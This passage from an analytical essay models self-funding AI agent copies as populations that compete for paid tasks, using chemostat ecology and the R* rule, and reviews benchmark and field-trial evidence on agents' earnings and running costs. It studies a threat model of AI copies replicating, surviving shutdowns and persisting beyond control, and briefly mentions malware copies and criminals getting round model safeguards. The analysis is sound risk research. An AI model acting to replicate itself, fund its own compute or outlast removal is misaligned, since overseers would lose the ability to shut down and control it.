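The ratio of income to compute cost is a poor guide to how fast the population grows. If hosts rented by the hour and a new copy needed only one hour's rent, k would be $2 and the example population would more than double every hour. With a start-up cost of $200, the same population would take days to double, even though the ratio is unchanged. Start-up costs therefore matter as much as the price of compute, and a developer who reports only the ratio leaves them out.

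### Two ways to die out

A lineage can persist only if a copy earns enough when it has the untouched pool to itself:

v f(I/e) > c + mk

In the example, the inequality compares $4.76 with $3.00. It corresponds to the chemostat's washout condition, with the untouched pool in place of fresh feed. *Sensitivity and Bifurcation Analysis of a DAE Model for a Microbial Electrolysis Cell* (2018) adds that, for bacteria, the empty vessel is a stable state when the condition fails and an unstable one when it holds. For copies, this means that a few newcomers to an empty market die out if the inequality fails and multiply if it holds.

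The condition can fail because the work pays too little for the time it takes. A copy that is always busy earns v/h, and if this is below c + mk, the lineage dies out however many tasks are open. If each task takes 4 hours instead of 2, for example, the copy earns at most $2.50 an hour but needs $3.00. The bracket in the formula for R* is then negative, so there is no break-even level. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) allows for this by defining the break-even concentration as the nutrient level at which growth equals removal, "when it exists".

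A lineage can also die out when the work pays well enough but there is too little of it, so the untouched pool is smaller than R*. If clients post only 5 tasks an hour instead of 100, the untouched pool holds 50 tasks, and the lineage needs 75. With 50 tasks in the pool, a copy earns $2.50 an hour, 50 cents of it profit, but the lineage still loses half its members about every 12 days.

More tasks, or a better way of finding them, would rescue the lineage with too little work but not the one whose work pays too little, which needs higher pay, faster work or lower costs. If developers test an agent by handing it one job after another and comparing its earnings with its costs, they measure v/h but leave out the search for work. The agent can do well in that test and still fail in a market. At an expected pay of $6.20, for example, an always-busy copy earns $3.10 an hour, which covers its costs,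 but R* is 1,500 and the untouched pool holds only 1,000.

Neither test depends on how many copies the lineage starts with. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that acquire computers by hacking. When these agents work independently, their population grows only if attempts to add agents succeed often enough to make up for losses, whatever its starting size. But Crawley and Tanaka assume that computers to take over never become scarce, so in their equation any population that can grow does so without limit. They note that scarcity would make the number of additions depend on population size. For copies that live on paid work, the task pool creates that dependence.

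### The example from the first copy to the last

A few copies in the example market barely affect the pool. Each hour, a copy can pay for 0.0138 new copies and has a 0.005 chance of being removed, so the population grows at 0.0088 per hour and first doubles in about 79 hours. Later doublings take longer because each copy takes tasks that others might have found. The table shows how much of the pool remains once it has adjusted to a given number of copies.

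| Copies | Open tasks | Time to find a task | Income per copy, per hour | Change in population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1,000 | 6 minutes | $4.76 | doubles in 79 hours |
| 110 | 500 | 12 minutes | $4.55 | doubles in 90 hours |
| 200 | 200 | 30 minutes | $4.00 | doubles in 139 hours |
| 270 | 100 | 1 hour | $3.33 | doubles in 416 hours |
| 308 | 75 | 1 hour 20 minutes | $3.00 | none |
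| 380 | 50 | 2 hours | $2.50 | halves in 277 hours |

Each doubling time applies only at the moment when the population has that size. Ignoring chance, a single copy would have about 270 descendants after a month, and growth would then almost stop.

The first hundred copies remove half the open tasks but lower one another's income by less than 5%, because the time needed to find each task rises only from 6 minutes to 12. Early growth therefore shows almost no sign of a limit, but income falls much faster once searching takes up a large part of the day.

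Bacteria on a limited food supply behave similarly. Orr and colleagues fitted Monod's curve to 143 growth assays of *E. coli* and used it to predict how growth per cell would depend on population density. They then measured the density in small chemostats run at different dilution rates. As predicted, growth per cell fell slowly at low density and steeply near the maximum. Their pumps changed food supply and losses together, but for copies, clients and hosts set these separately. Orr and colleagues only modelled the case where the two rates vary separately. Their model predicts the same slow fall at low density, but a gentler slope near the maximum when death rates are low. The example has that shape too, with the slope easing slightly after about 240 copies.

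We can check the final number of copies from their income and costs. At 75 open tasks, 7.5 expire each hour and copies take the other 92.5, which bring in $925. Each copy needs $3 an hour, so this supports about 308 copies. About $617 of the income pays for compute, and $308 for replacing the one or two copies that disappear each hour. *When individual life history matters* gives the general rule that the equilibrium number of consumers is the net supply of their resource, times the number of consumers each unit produces, divided by the death rate. With 0.05 new copies per task and a death rate of 0.015, which includes the running cost as before, this again comes to 308.

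This equilibrium is stable. If a host suddenly shuts down twenty copies, the rest find work more easily, earn more than $3 an hour and replace the missing ones. The population recovers about two-thirds of the loss in 78 hours. It doesn't overshoot, because the task pool adjusts within hours while the number of copies takes days to change.

At equilibrium, the 308 copies outnumber open tasks four to one. About 185 copies are working on tasks they have already claimed, and the other 123 are searching. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) warns that the saturating curve is a good approximation only when resources far outnumber consumers. The copy model avoids this problem if R counts only unclaimed tasks, because those are the only ones a searcher can find. Someone who measured R from a website that lists tasks until they are finished would count about 260 tasks instead of 75,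 and would predict an income of $4.19 an hour instead of $3.00.

Biologists usually estimate a and h in feeding experiments that hold the numbers of predators and prey fixed. Palamara, Capitán and Alonso (2021), in *The Stochastic Nature of Functional Responses*, derive the feeding curve for such an experiment and for a population that is free to change, and find that the parameters differ between the two. Values measured in a trial of one agent on a quiet platform may therefore be wrong for a market with three hundred agents.

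### Assumptions that could change the result

The model assumes that copies are identical and reinvest all their surplus, that pay is fixed, and that a failed attempt uses up the task. The assumptions about reinvestment and pay matter most, because a moderate departure from either can make a growing lineage die out.

If the example copies paid half their surplus to the developer, under the kind of tax that Qu and colleagues describe, each would need a surplus of $2 an hour to have $1 left to reinvest in replacements. R* would rise from 75 to 200 tasks, and the equilibrium population would fall from 308 copies to 200. A tax of about 64% would wipe out the lineage, so a developer seeking profit could limit or even eliminate the copies without any regulation.

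The growth equation also assumes that the lineage can spend every dollar on new copies immediately. This is nearly true of a large lineage with a shared wallet. With separate wallets, each copy must save its own $200, and a shutdown may destroy its savings. Even in the untouched pool, this takes 72 hours, and about 30% of copies are removed before they finish. If every copy starts with no savings, buys a second copy on reaching $200 and loses its savings when removed, the first doubling takes about 152 hours instead of 79, and R* rises from 75 to about 110. The figure of 75 is therefore the most favourable case for the copies.

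The assumption of fixed pay matters because only $4 of each $10 is left to pay for searching. A 20% pay cut removes half of that and doubles R* to 150. Below about $6.30 a task, the lineage can't survive even in the untouched pool. In practice, pay could well fall as copies multiply, and the market would then support fewer than 308.

Treating copies as identical causes less error. If some copies are luckier or better placed than others but their descendants don't inherit the advantage, the lineage still grows at roughly the average rate. Inherited differences matter more, because the better earners then become more common.

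Whether a failed attempt removes the task from the pool has no effect on R*, because a copy earns the same on average either way. It does affect how many copies the market can support. Suppose tasks pay $20, copies succeed half the time, and clients immediately relist every failed task. Each task then gets two attempts on average, and the same inflow supports about 617 copies instead of 308. But a client who has received useless work from an agent may hire a person instead, which removes the task from the copies' pool.

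## What AI agents earn and what they cost to run

The figures in the worked example were invented. Evidence about real agents comes from benchmarks, in which researchers give an agent jobs and count how many it does well enough, and from field trials, in which someone gives an agent money and tracks the balance. The best agents look close to breaking even on benchmarks but earn almost nothing in field trials.

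### Freelance jobs as a benchmark

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful benchmark for estimating what AI agents can earn, because its jobs have real prices. It contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The average fee was $632.60 and the median $200. The average project took a person 28.9 hours, so the freelancers made roughly $22 an hour.

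An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the 240 projects. The fees for those projects came to $1,720, out of a possible $143,991. That is about $7 per attempt, so Manus could have broken even only if its attempts cost no more than that on average. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

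Scores have risen quickly since then. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. (新智元's July 2026 article *AI打工大排行* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, because export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.) Both companies have since released newer models, so the best score today is probably higher.

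The Center capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The table compares these caps with the expected pay per attempt, which is the fee times the automation rate.

| Model | Automation rate | Expected pay at the average fee | Expected pay at the median fee | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
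| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |

At the average fee, Opus 4.8 would roughly break even if it spent its whole budget every time. The Center set the budgets high enough that most projects finish below them, so actual spending was lower and all three models may have been profitable. But this depends on a few expensive projects, and on a typical $200 job each model would have to spend well under half its budget to make a profit. Fable 5 also isn't clearly the best earner, since it passes about twice as often as Opus 4.8 but has three times the budget.

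A copy could improve these figures by choosing larger jobs. The Center found that agents' success rates are no lower on projects that take people longer, so a $2,000 project may be no harder for an agent than a $200 one.

Fable 5 would gain even more by knowing in advance which jobs it can do, because it fails on 84% of projects and pays for the computing every time. If it attempted only the projects it was going to pass, it would still make $50 on a $200 job when the computing cost the full $150. Agents seem to be bad at predicting which jobs they can do. The Center reports that they are too optimistic about their own output. When it built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its crude 3D model.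 The judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice this.

A developer could instead restrict a lineage to kinds of work that agents usually do well. In the first round of tests, these included creating sound effects and logos, separating vocals from music, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

### Why benchmark value is not income

The fee attached to a Remote Labor Index project is what the work cost when a person did it, and a client might not pay an agent the same. The test also leaves out the search for clients, since the agent is given every brief, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained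 for a high score to imply that an agent could do a whole job.

Other benchmarks are less direct evidence of what agents can earn. In *$OneMillion-Bench*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give agents 400 expert-written problems in law, finance, industry, healthcare and natural science, and grade the answers against criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance with professional rules. That is a sensible way to measure expertise, but a client may well pay nothing, rather than 60% of the fee, for work that meets 60% of the criteria.

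An agent's benchmark score can be much higher than its pass rate. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks in 55 fields, written with more than 250 industry experts. On the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's page for the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 has a score of 63.2% and a pass rate of 38.2%.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) lists an estimated price for each of 100 office tasks and the time a person needs to do it, which averages 2.32 hours. All the models tested were much cheaper and faster than people, but none matched the quality of human work. Low cost alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent can earn enough from such tasks to pay for its compute, because clients who need human quality won't buy its work, and those who don't can run the model themselves.

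In March 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks, citing the Remote Labor Index and $OneMillion-Bench. They also noted that such benchmarks test one isolated task at a time, while an agent supporting itself has to keep working for weeks across several platforms. A few people have tried running such an agent.

### Agents with a balance to live on

The platform build or die gives each agent a machine, a cryptocurrency wallet, an email address and a deposit, and stops the agent when the money runs out. Agents can sell small online services, such as looking up current cryptocurrency prices, and charge for each request.

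build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists the eight public agents that had spent the most by April 2026. Each was 37 days old, and together they had spent $51.73, or about 17 cents a day each. Each deposit is listed at $15 or slightly more. The excess almost exactly matches the number of one-cent requests where the site reports both, which suggests that it represents earnings. If so, the eight agents had earned about $1.02 between them, 2% of what they had spent.

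All eight agents were still running, but only because they had spent about half their deposits or less. At 17 cents a day, $15 lasts nearly three months with no income. An agent spending at that rate needs 17 or 18 one-cent requests a day to break even, and the busiest service had received 32 requests in total.

Some of that income also came from other agents. build or die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* describes an agent called theking, which made 49 paid calls to or from other agents in 26 days, worth 49 cents in total at a cent each. Payments between agents add no money to the population, so it can't sustain itself on them. In the model, only tasks paid for from outside the population count as inflow.

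It is unclear how many agents survived the first season, which is now offline. The platform's maker wrote on Product Hunt that 13 of the first 23 had died, including one that spent $11 a day and lasted less than a week. build or die's *The Graveyard* later listed 66 dead agents. Among twenty of these, six had exhausted their budgets, users had stopped five, and nine have no listed cause. One agent, base-bridge, ran for 950 cycles and, according to its epitaph, never had a caller.

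Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and more expensive trial in Japan, described in *OpenLife*. They started six agents, each organised around its own survival, with a fixed initial balance of $600. The agents used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including one small enough to run locally. No agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so on 9 May the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day.

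One of the six, sami, evidently published an account of its finances under the name samiopenlife. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* attributes the $50 to a single contract in the agent's second week, for a program that watches for mentions of a client. The $2,370 is exactly 79 days at $30, so it looks like a budget rather than a record of spending, and the amounts in the research paper come to roughly half as much. Masumori and colleagues also report a different first income, from a $5 book of essays that a stranger bought on day 85. They count only money earned outside tasks they had assigned, which may explain why they leave out the $50.

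The income is tiny in either version. Fifty dollars in 79 days is 63 cents a day, or 2.6 cents an hour, while running costs are 63 cents an hour on the smaller allowance.

The post reports that the publishing site dev.to banned the agent's account after about 30 days and the Japanese site Zenn suspended its account, both without explanation. Qiita, another publishing site, limited how often it could post. All its bids failed on NEAR Agent Market, a marketplace for AI agents, and its listing on ClawGig, a similar site, brought no jobs. Within 40 days, all five channels had closed or failed. The agent kept running because its sponsor kept paying, but the account closures cut it off from buyers. In the model, they therefore lower the rate at which a copy finds tasks rather than raise the removal rate.

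Smaller trials had similar results:

- In *AI Startup Race Week 1*, seven agents with $100 each built 764 web pages in a week, spent $70 between them and earned nothing.
- Mark, in *I Ran a Company with 11 AI Agents for 30 Days*, counted 896 completed tasks and eight products, also with no revenue.
- The agent in *The $200/Month CEO* sent more than 240 sales emails and got one real reply. It shared an email domain with many other agents, and the domain had no reputation with spam filters.
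- A person working with an agent made one $47 sale in a month, against $411 of overheads, according to *30 days building with ClawdBot. $47 revenue, $411 overhead*.

This evidence is weak. Most of it is self-reported by people who wanted an audience for their experiments. People with profitable agents have a reason to keep quiet, so the published cases may be worse than average. But novelty brings in buyers that later agents wouldn't have, and people often helped the agents. Masumori and colleagues, for example, opened accounts and repaired failures for theirs. Many of the agents ran on models older or cheaper than today's best.

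In the most successful case, which Qu and colleagues cite from a report by Benavides, an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That would cover many agents' running costs, but it is only about 10 cents a post and depends on a platform that pays for posts. Publishing platforms can also close an agent's account, as sami found.

Even so, the trials point to the same cause: the agents could produce things, but few people bought them. Masumori and colleagues similarly conclude that a model that is good at solving problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems worth solving for its own survival.

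### A simulation with guaranteed buyers

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) simulates agents that don't need to find customers. The agents ran in groups of six for up to 25 days. Each began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day to upkeep and 0.08 with each use of its model, and stopped when it had none left. Every day the group could attempt three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. An automatic checker awarded the units for any correct answer.

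Each agent used its model about 23 times a day, which brought its average running cost to just under 5 units a day. The puzzles offered 70 units a day, enough to support about 14 agents. But in the twelve main runs, agents earned 944 units against total costs of about 3,840. They survived for 11 days on average, largely on their starting energy.

The simulated agents solved 62 puzzles and earned an average of 15 units for each, so nearly all must have been the easiest kind. They ran short of money even though paid work was available, because most of it was too hard for them. In the field trials, the limit seems to have been demand rather than skill. Thinking made up 38% of the simulated agents' total costs, and some of it went on messages and elections. Zhang and Shang chose the rewards and the upkeep, so the shortfall isn't evidence about real prices, but it does show that guaranteed buyers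 aren't enough to keep agents solvent.

### The price of an hour's work

Running costs depend mainly on the model and on how much of the time it is active. Snorkel AI gives estimated costs and running times for 147 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. Dividing cost by running time gives a price per hour of continuous work.

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per hour | Cost per attempt | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
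| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | $7.33 | $9.12 | $24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | $7.52 | $7.48 | $22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | $2.57 | $2.16 | $7 |

The last column is the fee at which an agent breaks even while it has work, if clients pay only for work that passes. GPT-6 Sol breaks even at less than a third of the fee the other two need, though its pass rate is slightly lower. It is the best of the three for a lineage that must cover its own costs, unless clients pay much more for the harder tasks.

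An agent that buys inference by the token pays very little while it waits, unless it wakes often. Early in the OpenLife trial, the agent sami woke every 5 minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. According to "build or die", a lightly active agent on a small model costs $3 to $15 a month, while one that wakes often and uses a leading model can cost $200 to $2,000.

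A copy that hosts its own model pays rent on the machine whether or not it has work. The amount of hardware it needs depends on the size of the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a data-centre processor has 140 gigabytes of memory and rents for $3 an hour. Four processors would hold the weights but leave little memory for the text in progress, so the copy might rent eight, for $24 an hour.

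An AI copy that always has paid work must earn $24 an hour to pay for its compute, slightly more than the human freelancers in the Remote Labor Index made. If it has paid work only 10% of the time, it must earn $240 for each hour worked. Both figures are proportional to the rental price of compute, and neither includes the cost of replacing lost copies.

The copy could do several jobs at once, or share the machine with other copies. Ten copies sharing it would each pay $2.40 an hour, close to the cost of GPT-6 Sol, if all ten were busy and the machine could handle the load. The copy could also save money by running a small model. One with 26 billion weights, the size that one OpenLife agent ran locally, takes up 13 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so it would fit on a single processor. It would cost $3 an hour on the same assumptions, but the copy would probably win less work. A new copy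 that doesn't yet have enough work to stay busy is therefore much better off buying tokens from a shared service.

### On which side of the threshold

Current agents probably earn more than they need to break even while doing well-specified digital work. Few professional tasks that take an hour or more of computing can be worth less than the $7 that GPT-6 Sol needs to break even. Reports, charts, simple code and audio editing are the best candidates. Architecture and 3D design are more doubtful because the output often looks finished but fails on inspection.

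The difficulty for an agent is covering its running costs between jobs. Suppose GPT-6 Sol could sell work of the kind in Agents' Last Exam for $50, the fee for sami's one contract. With a 32.2% pass rate, an attempt would earn $16.10 on average and cost $2.16. The remaining $13.94 would pay for about five and a half hours of active searching, but sami found only one $50 job in 79 days.

An agent could spend less while waiting for work. At Build or Die's cost of 17 cents a day, an income like Sami's would have left a comfortable profit. But the eight agents that ran at that cost seem to have earned only about a third of a cent a day each, so it isn't clear that an agent can cut its costs that far and still find buyers. On present evidence, agents that must find their own customers are well below the threshold, but an agent whose developer has already arranged a steady supply of suitable jobs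 could be above it.

The best score by an AI agent on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, doubling about every three months. Part of the rise came from better tools and bigger budgets. The Center gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, so each attempt may also have cost more.

Demand for simple freelance work is falling. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Clients who once paid for a translation or a poster can now ask a chatbot instead of posting a job. These small jobs would have been the easiest for an unknown agent to win.

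Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while the average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The two findings may describe different jobs, with pay falling for simply producing things with AI and larger budgets going to complicated projects that include it. Clients for many of these complicated projects ask for expert experience, which a new agent can't show.

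In the worked example, the lineage would survive a 29.3% drop in new tasks. The untouched pool would shrink from 1,000 tasks to 707, still far above the 75 that copies need. But the market would support about 211 copies instead of 308.

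## Competition between lineages for paid tasks

The 308 copies in the worked example had no competitors. If a second lineage sells the same work, the two compete for the same pool of open tasks. Ecologists predict the outcome with the R* rule. When several types live on one limiting resource, the type that can persist at the lowest level of that resource displaces all the others, even if another type grows faster when the resource is plentiful. Among copies, that type is the lineage that needs the fewest open tasks to break even.

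### A slower lineage that needs less work

Suppose a rival lineage uses a small model that costs much less to run than the first lineage's. The rival takes twice as long on each task, and clients accept its work less often. It finds tasks as quickly as the first lineage and loses copies at the same rate.

| | First lineage | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pay per attempt (v) | $10 | $8 |
| Hours per task (h) | 2 | 4 |
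| Running cost per hour (c) | $2 | $0.50 |
| Start-up cost (k) | $200 | $120 |
| Profit per hour in the untouched pool | $2.76 | $1.45 |
| Growth per hour in the untouched pool | 0.0088 | 0.0071 |
| Break-even task level (R*) | 75 | 31 |
| Copies the market supports, if alone | 308 | 705 |

The rival can persist with far fewer tasks in the pool because it needs only $1.10 an hour, 50 cents to run and 60 cents to replace lost copies. Four hours of work use up $4.40 of the $8 it earns, and the remaining $3.60 pays for more than three hours of searching. The first lineage can afford only 1 hour and 20 minutes. A developer who tested both agents in an empty market would still choose the first, which makes nearly twice the profit and multiplies faster there.

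This decides the contest even if the first lineage has already settled at 308 copies and 75 open tasks when a few rival copies arrive. Each newcomer earns $1.50 an hour and has $1 left after its running cost. That buys 0.0083 of a new copy per hour, more than the removal rate of 0.005, so the rival population grows. As it takes more tasks, the number open falls below 75, and the first lineage can no longer replace its losses. The rival keeps growing until only 31 tasks are open.

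The reverse invasion fails because a few copies of the first lineage in a market with 31 open tasks would earn $1.90 an hour, less than their $2 running cost. Half of them would be gone in about five days.

Sze-Bi Hsu, Stephen Hubbell and Paul Waltman proved in 1977 that the species with the lowest break-even concentration wins in a chemostat, for growth curves of Monod's form and a single loss rate. Hsu extended the proof the next year to species with different death rates. The equations for copies have the same form as Hsu's if running cost counts as part of the death rate, so the theorem covers them too. It holds for any number of competitors, provided only that no two have the same break-even level. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* states this condition as an assumption. Tilman made the rule a central part of ecology with his 1982 book *Resource Competition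 and Community Structure*.

The theorem gives the final outcome, but the losing lineage can do well for some time first. In the next table, both lineages start with ten copies in an untouched market. The calculation leaves out chance and assumes that the pool adjusts at once.

| Week | First lineage | Rival | Open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 930 |
| 1 | 42 | 33 | 720 |
| 2 | 150 | 98 | 200 |
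| 3 | 190 | 200 | 72 |
| 4 | 160 | 310 | 56 |
| 8 | 12 | 670 | 33 |

The first lineage leads by about three to two near the end of the second week, when about 270 tasks are open. The two lineages grow equally fast at that number of open tasks, and the rival grows faster when fewer are open. The rival eventually wins, so someone who watched only the first two weeks would probably predict the wrong winner. If the rival arrived as a single copy in a market that the first lineage had already filled, it would need more than eight weeks to reach a hundred copies.

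The rival's advantage depends on clients accepting its work. If its expected pay fell from $8 to below about $5.90, its R* would rise above 75 and the first lineage would win.

The advantage also depends on the removal rate. Frequent removal favors the lineage that can replace copies faster, which is the first lineage while tasks are plentiful. If hosts and platforms remove more than 1.1% of copies an hour, instead of 0.5%, the first lineage has the lower R*. Above 1.2% the rival can't survive even alone, and above 1.4% neither can. A host that shuts copies down faster may therefore change which lineage wins before it eliminates both.

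### Experiments with bacteria and algae

Microbiologists have seen the same reversal. Kuenen, Boonstra and colleagues grew natural mixtures of bacteria in a phosphate-limited chemostat (*Competition for inorganic substrates among chemoorganotrophic and chemolithotrophic bacteria*, 1977). A *Spirillum* took over at low dilution rates and an unidentified rod-shaped bacterium at high ones. They got the same result when they repeated the competition using pure cultures of the two.

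The growth measurements explain why. The rod had a higher maximum growth rate than the *Spirillum* (0.48 per hour against 0.24), but it needed more phosphate to reach half its maximum (66 nanomoles per litre against 27). With these figures, the formula for S* gives a changeover at a dilution rate of about 0.07 per hour. At 0.15 per hour, for example, the rod breaks even at 30 nanomoles per litre and the *Spirillum* at 45, so the rod should win.

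The best-known test of the theory is a set of experiments that Hansen and Hubbell published in 1980. They ranked bacteria by a quantity J, which is the break-even concentration under another name. In the first experiment, the bacteria depended on a feed with 100 micrograms of tryptophan per litre, at a dilution rate of 0.06 per hour:

| | *E. coli* | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate (per hour) | 0.81 | 0.91 |
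| Half-saturation constant (micrograms per litre) | 3 | 310 |
| Break-even concentration (micrograms per litre) | 0.24 | 22 |

*E. coli* won, although *Pseudomonas* outnumbered it about 200 to one at the start.

Writers often cite the contest between *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* for tryptophan as a case of the slower grower winning, but *E. coli* was slower only in its maximum growth rate. *Determination of phage load and administration time in simulated occurrences* (Plunder, Burkard and colleagues, 2022) used the same contest in a model of virus treatments for bacterial infection. The calculated growth rates in the fresh feed were 0.79 per hour for *E. coli* and 0.22 for *Pseudomonas*. By Monod's formula, *Pseudomonas* would have grown faster only with about 25 times as much tryptophan. The phosphate experiments are a better test of the surprising part of the rule, because in them one species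 grows faster at first and the other later.

In their other two experiments, Hansen and Hubbell used two strains of *E. coli* that had the same half-saturation constant but grew at different speeds. In the first, the faster strain won. In the second, they added enough of an antibiotic to slow that strain until both had the same J, and the two strains coexisted, as the theory predicts for a tie.

*Effect of the dilution rate on microbial competition* applies the J criterion to *Nitrobacter* and *Nitrospira*, two kinds of bacteria that live on nitrite. Microbiologists usually describe *Nitrobacter* as growing fast and *Nitrospira* as getting by on little nitrite, so they expect *Nitrospira* to win wherever nitrite is scarce. The paper finds that *Nitrobacter* can also win at low nitrite, depending on the dilution rate. These descriptions are therefore not enough to predict the winner, which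 requires calculating R* at the loss rate that applies.

Tilman tested the rule on diatoms, single-celled algae that need silicate for their shells. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* describes experiments in which *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna* competed at temperatures from 8° to 24°C. Measurements of each species growing alone correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it. At 20°C, the measured silicate needs of the two species did not differ significantly, but *Synedra* still displaced *Asterionella* from every starting mixture.

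So a difference in R* too small to measure can decide the outcome. R* is harder to measure for agents because it combines several uncertain quantities and is sensitive to some of them. If the first lineage's expected pay were $9 instead of $10, its R* would be 100 instead of 75. We can confidently use the rule to predict the winner when the estimates are 31 and 75, but we would have much less confidence if they were 70 and 75.

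Ecologists have argued over how far the rule holds outside such experiments. In 2005 Miller and colleagues reviewed 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's work and found only 26 studies with well-designed tests of its predictions. They counted eight papers that supported the R* rule and five that did not. Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman disputed this count in "Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?" (2007). They had first-hand knowledge of some of the five, and concluded that 12 of the 13 papers supported the rule and that the other did not meet the conditions for a proper test. They added that the literature on microbes and aquatic life contained many more supporting experiments.

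Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, replied that they too had found that most of the well-conducted experiments supported the hypothesis. They objected that there were so few of these experiments, and that most used algae or other freshwater producers in laboratories. Predictions about supply and consumption rates had received especially little testing.

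The two sides disagree less than it seems from the counts. The R* rule is reliable for small organisms in well-mixed water with one scarce nutrient, and nobody has tested it much elsewhere. A freelance market is quite different, because its tasks vary, different copies may see different listings, and a client who liked one seller may return to it without looking at others. Each of these differences protects an established lineage from a rival with a lower R*.

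### Established AI services as competitors

The most important competitor of a self-funding lineage may be an ordinary AI company. In an online discussion in July 2026, one participant used this to argue that an AI beyond anyone's control would have trouble supporting itself. Running a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on one's own hardware is difficult and expensive, especially without a large company's economies of scale, and the best models keep getting larger. An AI that lives by selling its work can't settle for a smaller model as a hobbyist can, because it bids for the same hosting as firms that use the best models available.

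The argument is that earnings depend on ability relative to competitors. Someone who had owned GPT-3 in 2011 could have made a fortune with it, but a business built on GPT-3 today would lose its customers to sellers with newer models. According to the same participant, this is also why so few people earn the "passive income with AI" that advertisements promise, since those who try have the same tools as everyone else and less money.

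In the model's terms, the argument is that the company has the lower R*. Suppose a company's service does the same tasks as the first lineage, at the same speed and for the same pay, but costs $1 an hour per instance because its machines are always full. Nobody shuts it down, so it has no replacements to pay for. If the company adds instances as long as each new one covers its cost, it breaks even at about 12 open tasks. At that level, the first lineage earns $1 an hour, half its running cost. The rival earns 67 cents, which covers its running cost of 50 cents but not its replacements, and half its copies disappear every eight days.

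This assumes that the company is willing to break even. If it wanted a profit of more than about 90 cents an hour on each instance, it would stop expanding while more than 31 tasks were still open, and the rival could survive on those tasks. The copies have no shareholders, but a developer who taxes them has the same effect. Established services therefore threaten self-funding copies most where the services compete hard with one another, and least where one company can keep its margins high. A company could also respond by cutting its prices.

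One reply to the original argument was that small models will become much cheaper to run while keeping the abilities a self-supporting AI needs. That would help copies cover their costs, but companies can run small models too. If every cost in the example halved, the first lineage's R* would drop from 75 to 21 and the company's from 12 to about 6, so the company would still win. Cheaper models would change the outcome only if they removed the advantage of size. A model that runs well on one cheap machine might do that if clients wouldn't pay extra for a better one.

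The same reply raised the possibility that AIs would write self-replicating malware. A company's lower costs wouldn't affect such copies, because they don't pay for compute.

A more serious objection is that lawful companies refuse some work, such as fraud and break-ins. A lineage doing that work would not have to match the companies' R*, but it would still have competitors. The participant in the July discussion pointed out that criminals can also use leading models by getting round the safeguards, and suggested that governments may quietly let friendly hackers use the best ones.

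Copies doing illegal work would probably also lose accounts and machines more often. If the removal rate in the example doubled to 1% an hour, R* would rise from 75 to 200 for the first lineage and from 31 to 142 for the rival. The pool would then need at least 20 new tasks an hour to support the first lineage, up from 7.5, and at least 14 to support the rival, up from 3. A lineage that would lose in the open market can persist in a closed one, but only if the closed market is large enough to make up for the extra losses.

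Companies also compete when clients give a job to a chatbot instead of posting it. This reduces the inflow of tasks but leaves R* unchanged. If it removed 90% of the tasks in the example, the untouched pool would shrink from 1,000 to 100, still above 75. The first lineage could therefore persist, whereas a competitor in the same pool with a lower R* would eliminate it. But it would have about eight copies instead of 308, few enough that bad luck could wipe it out.

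### Lineages with different skills

Real lineages sell more than one kind of work. An agent that can write reports and clean up data earns money from both, and a dollar from either buys the same amount of compute. Ecologists call such resources substitutable. *Pure competition of multiple species during mixed-substrate microbial growth* extends resource theory to microbes that can live on either of two foods or on both at once.

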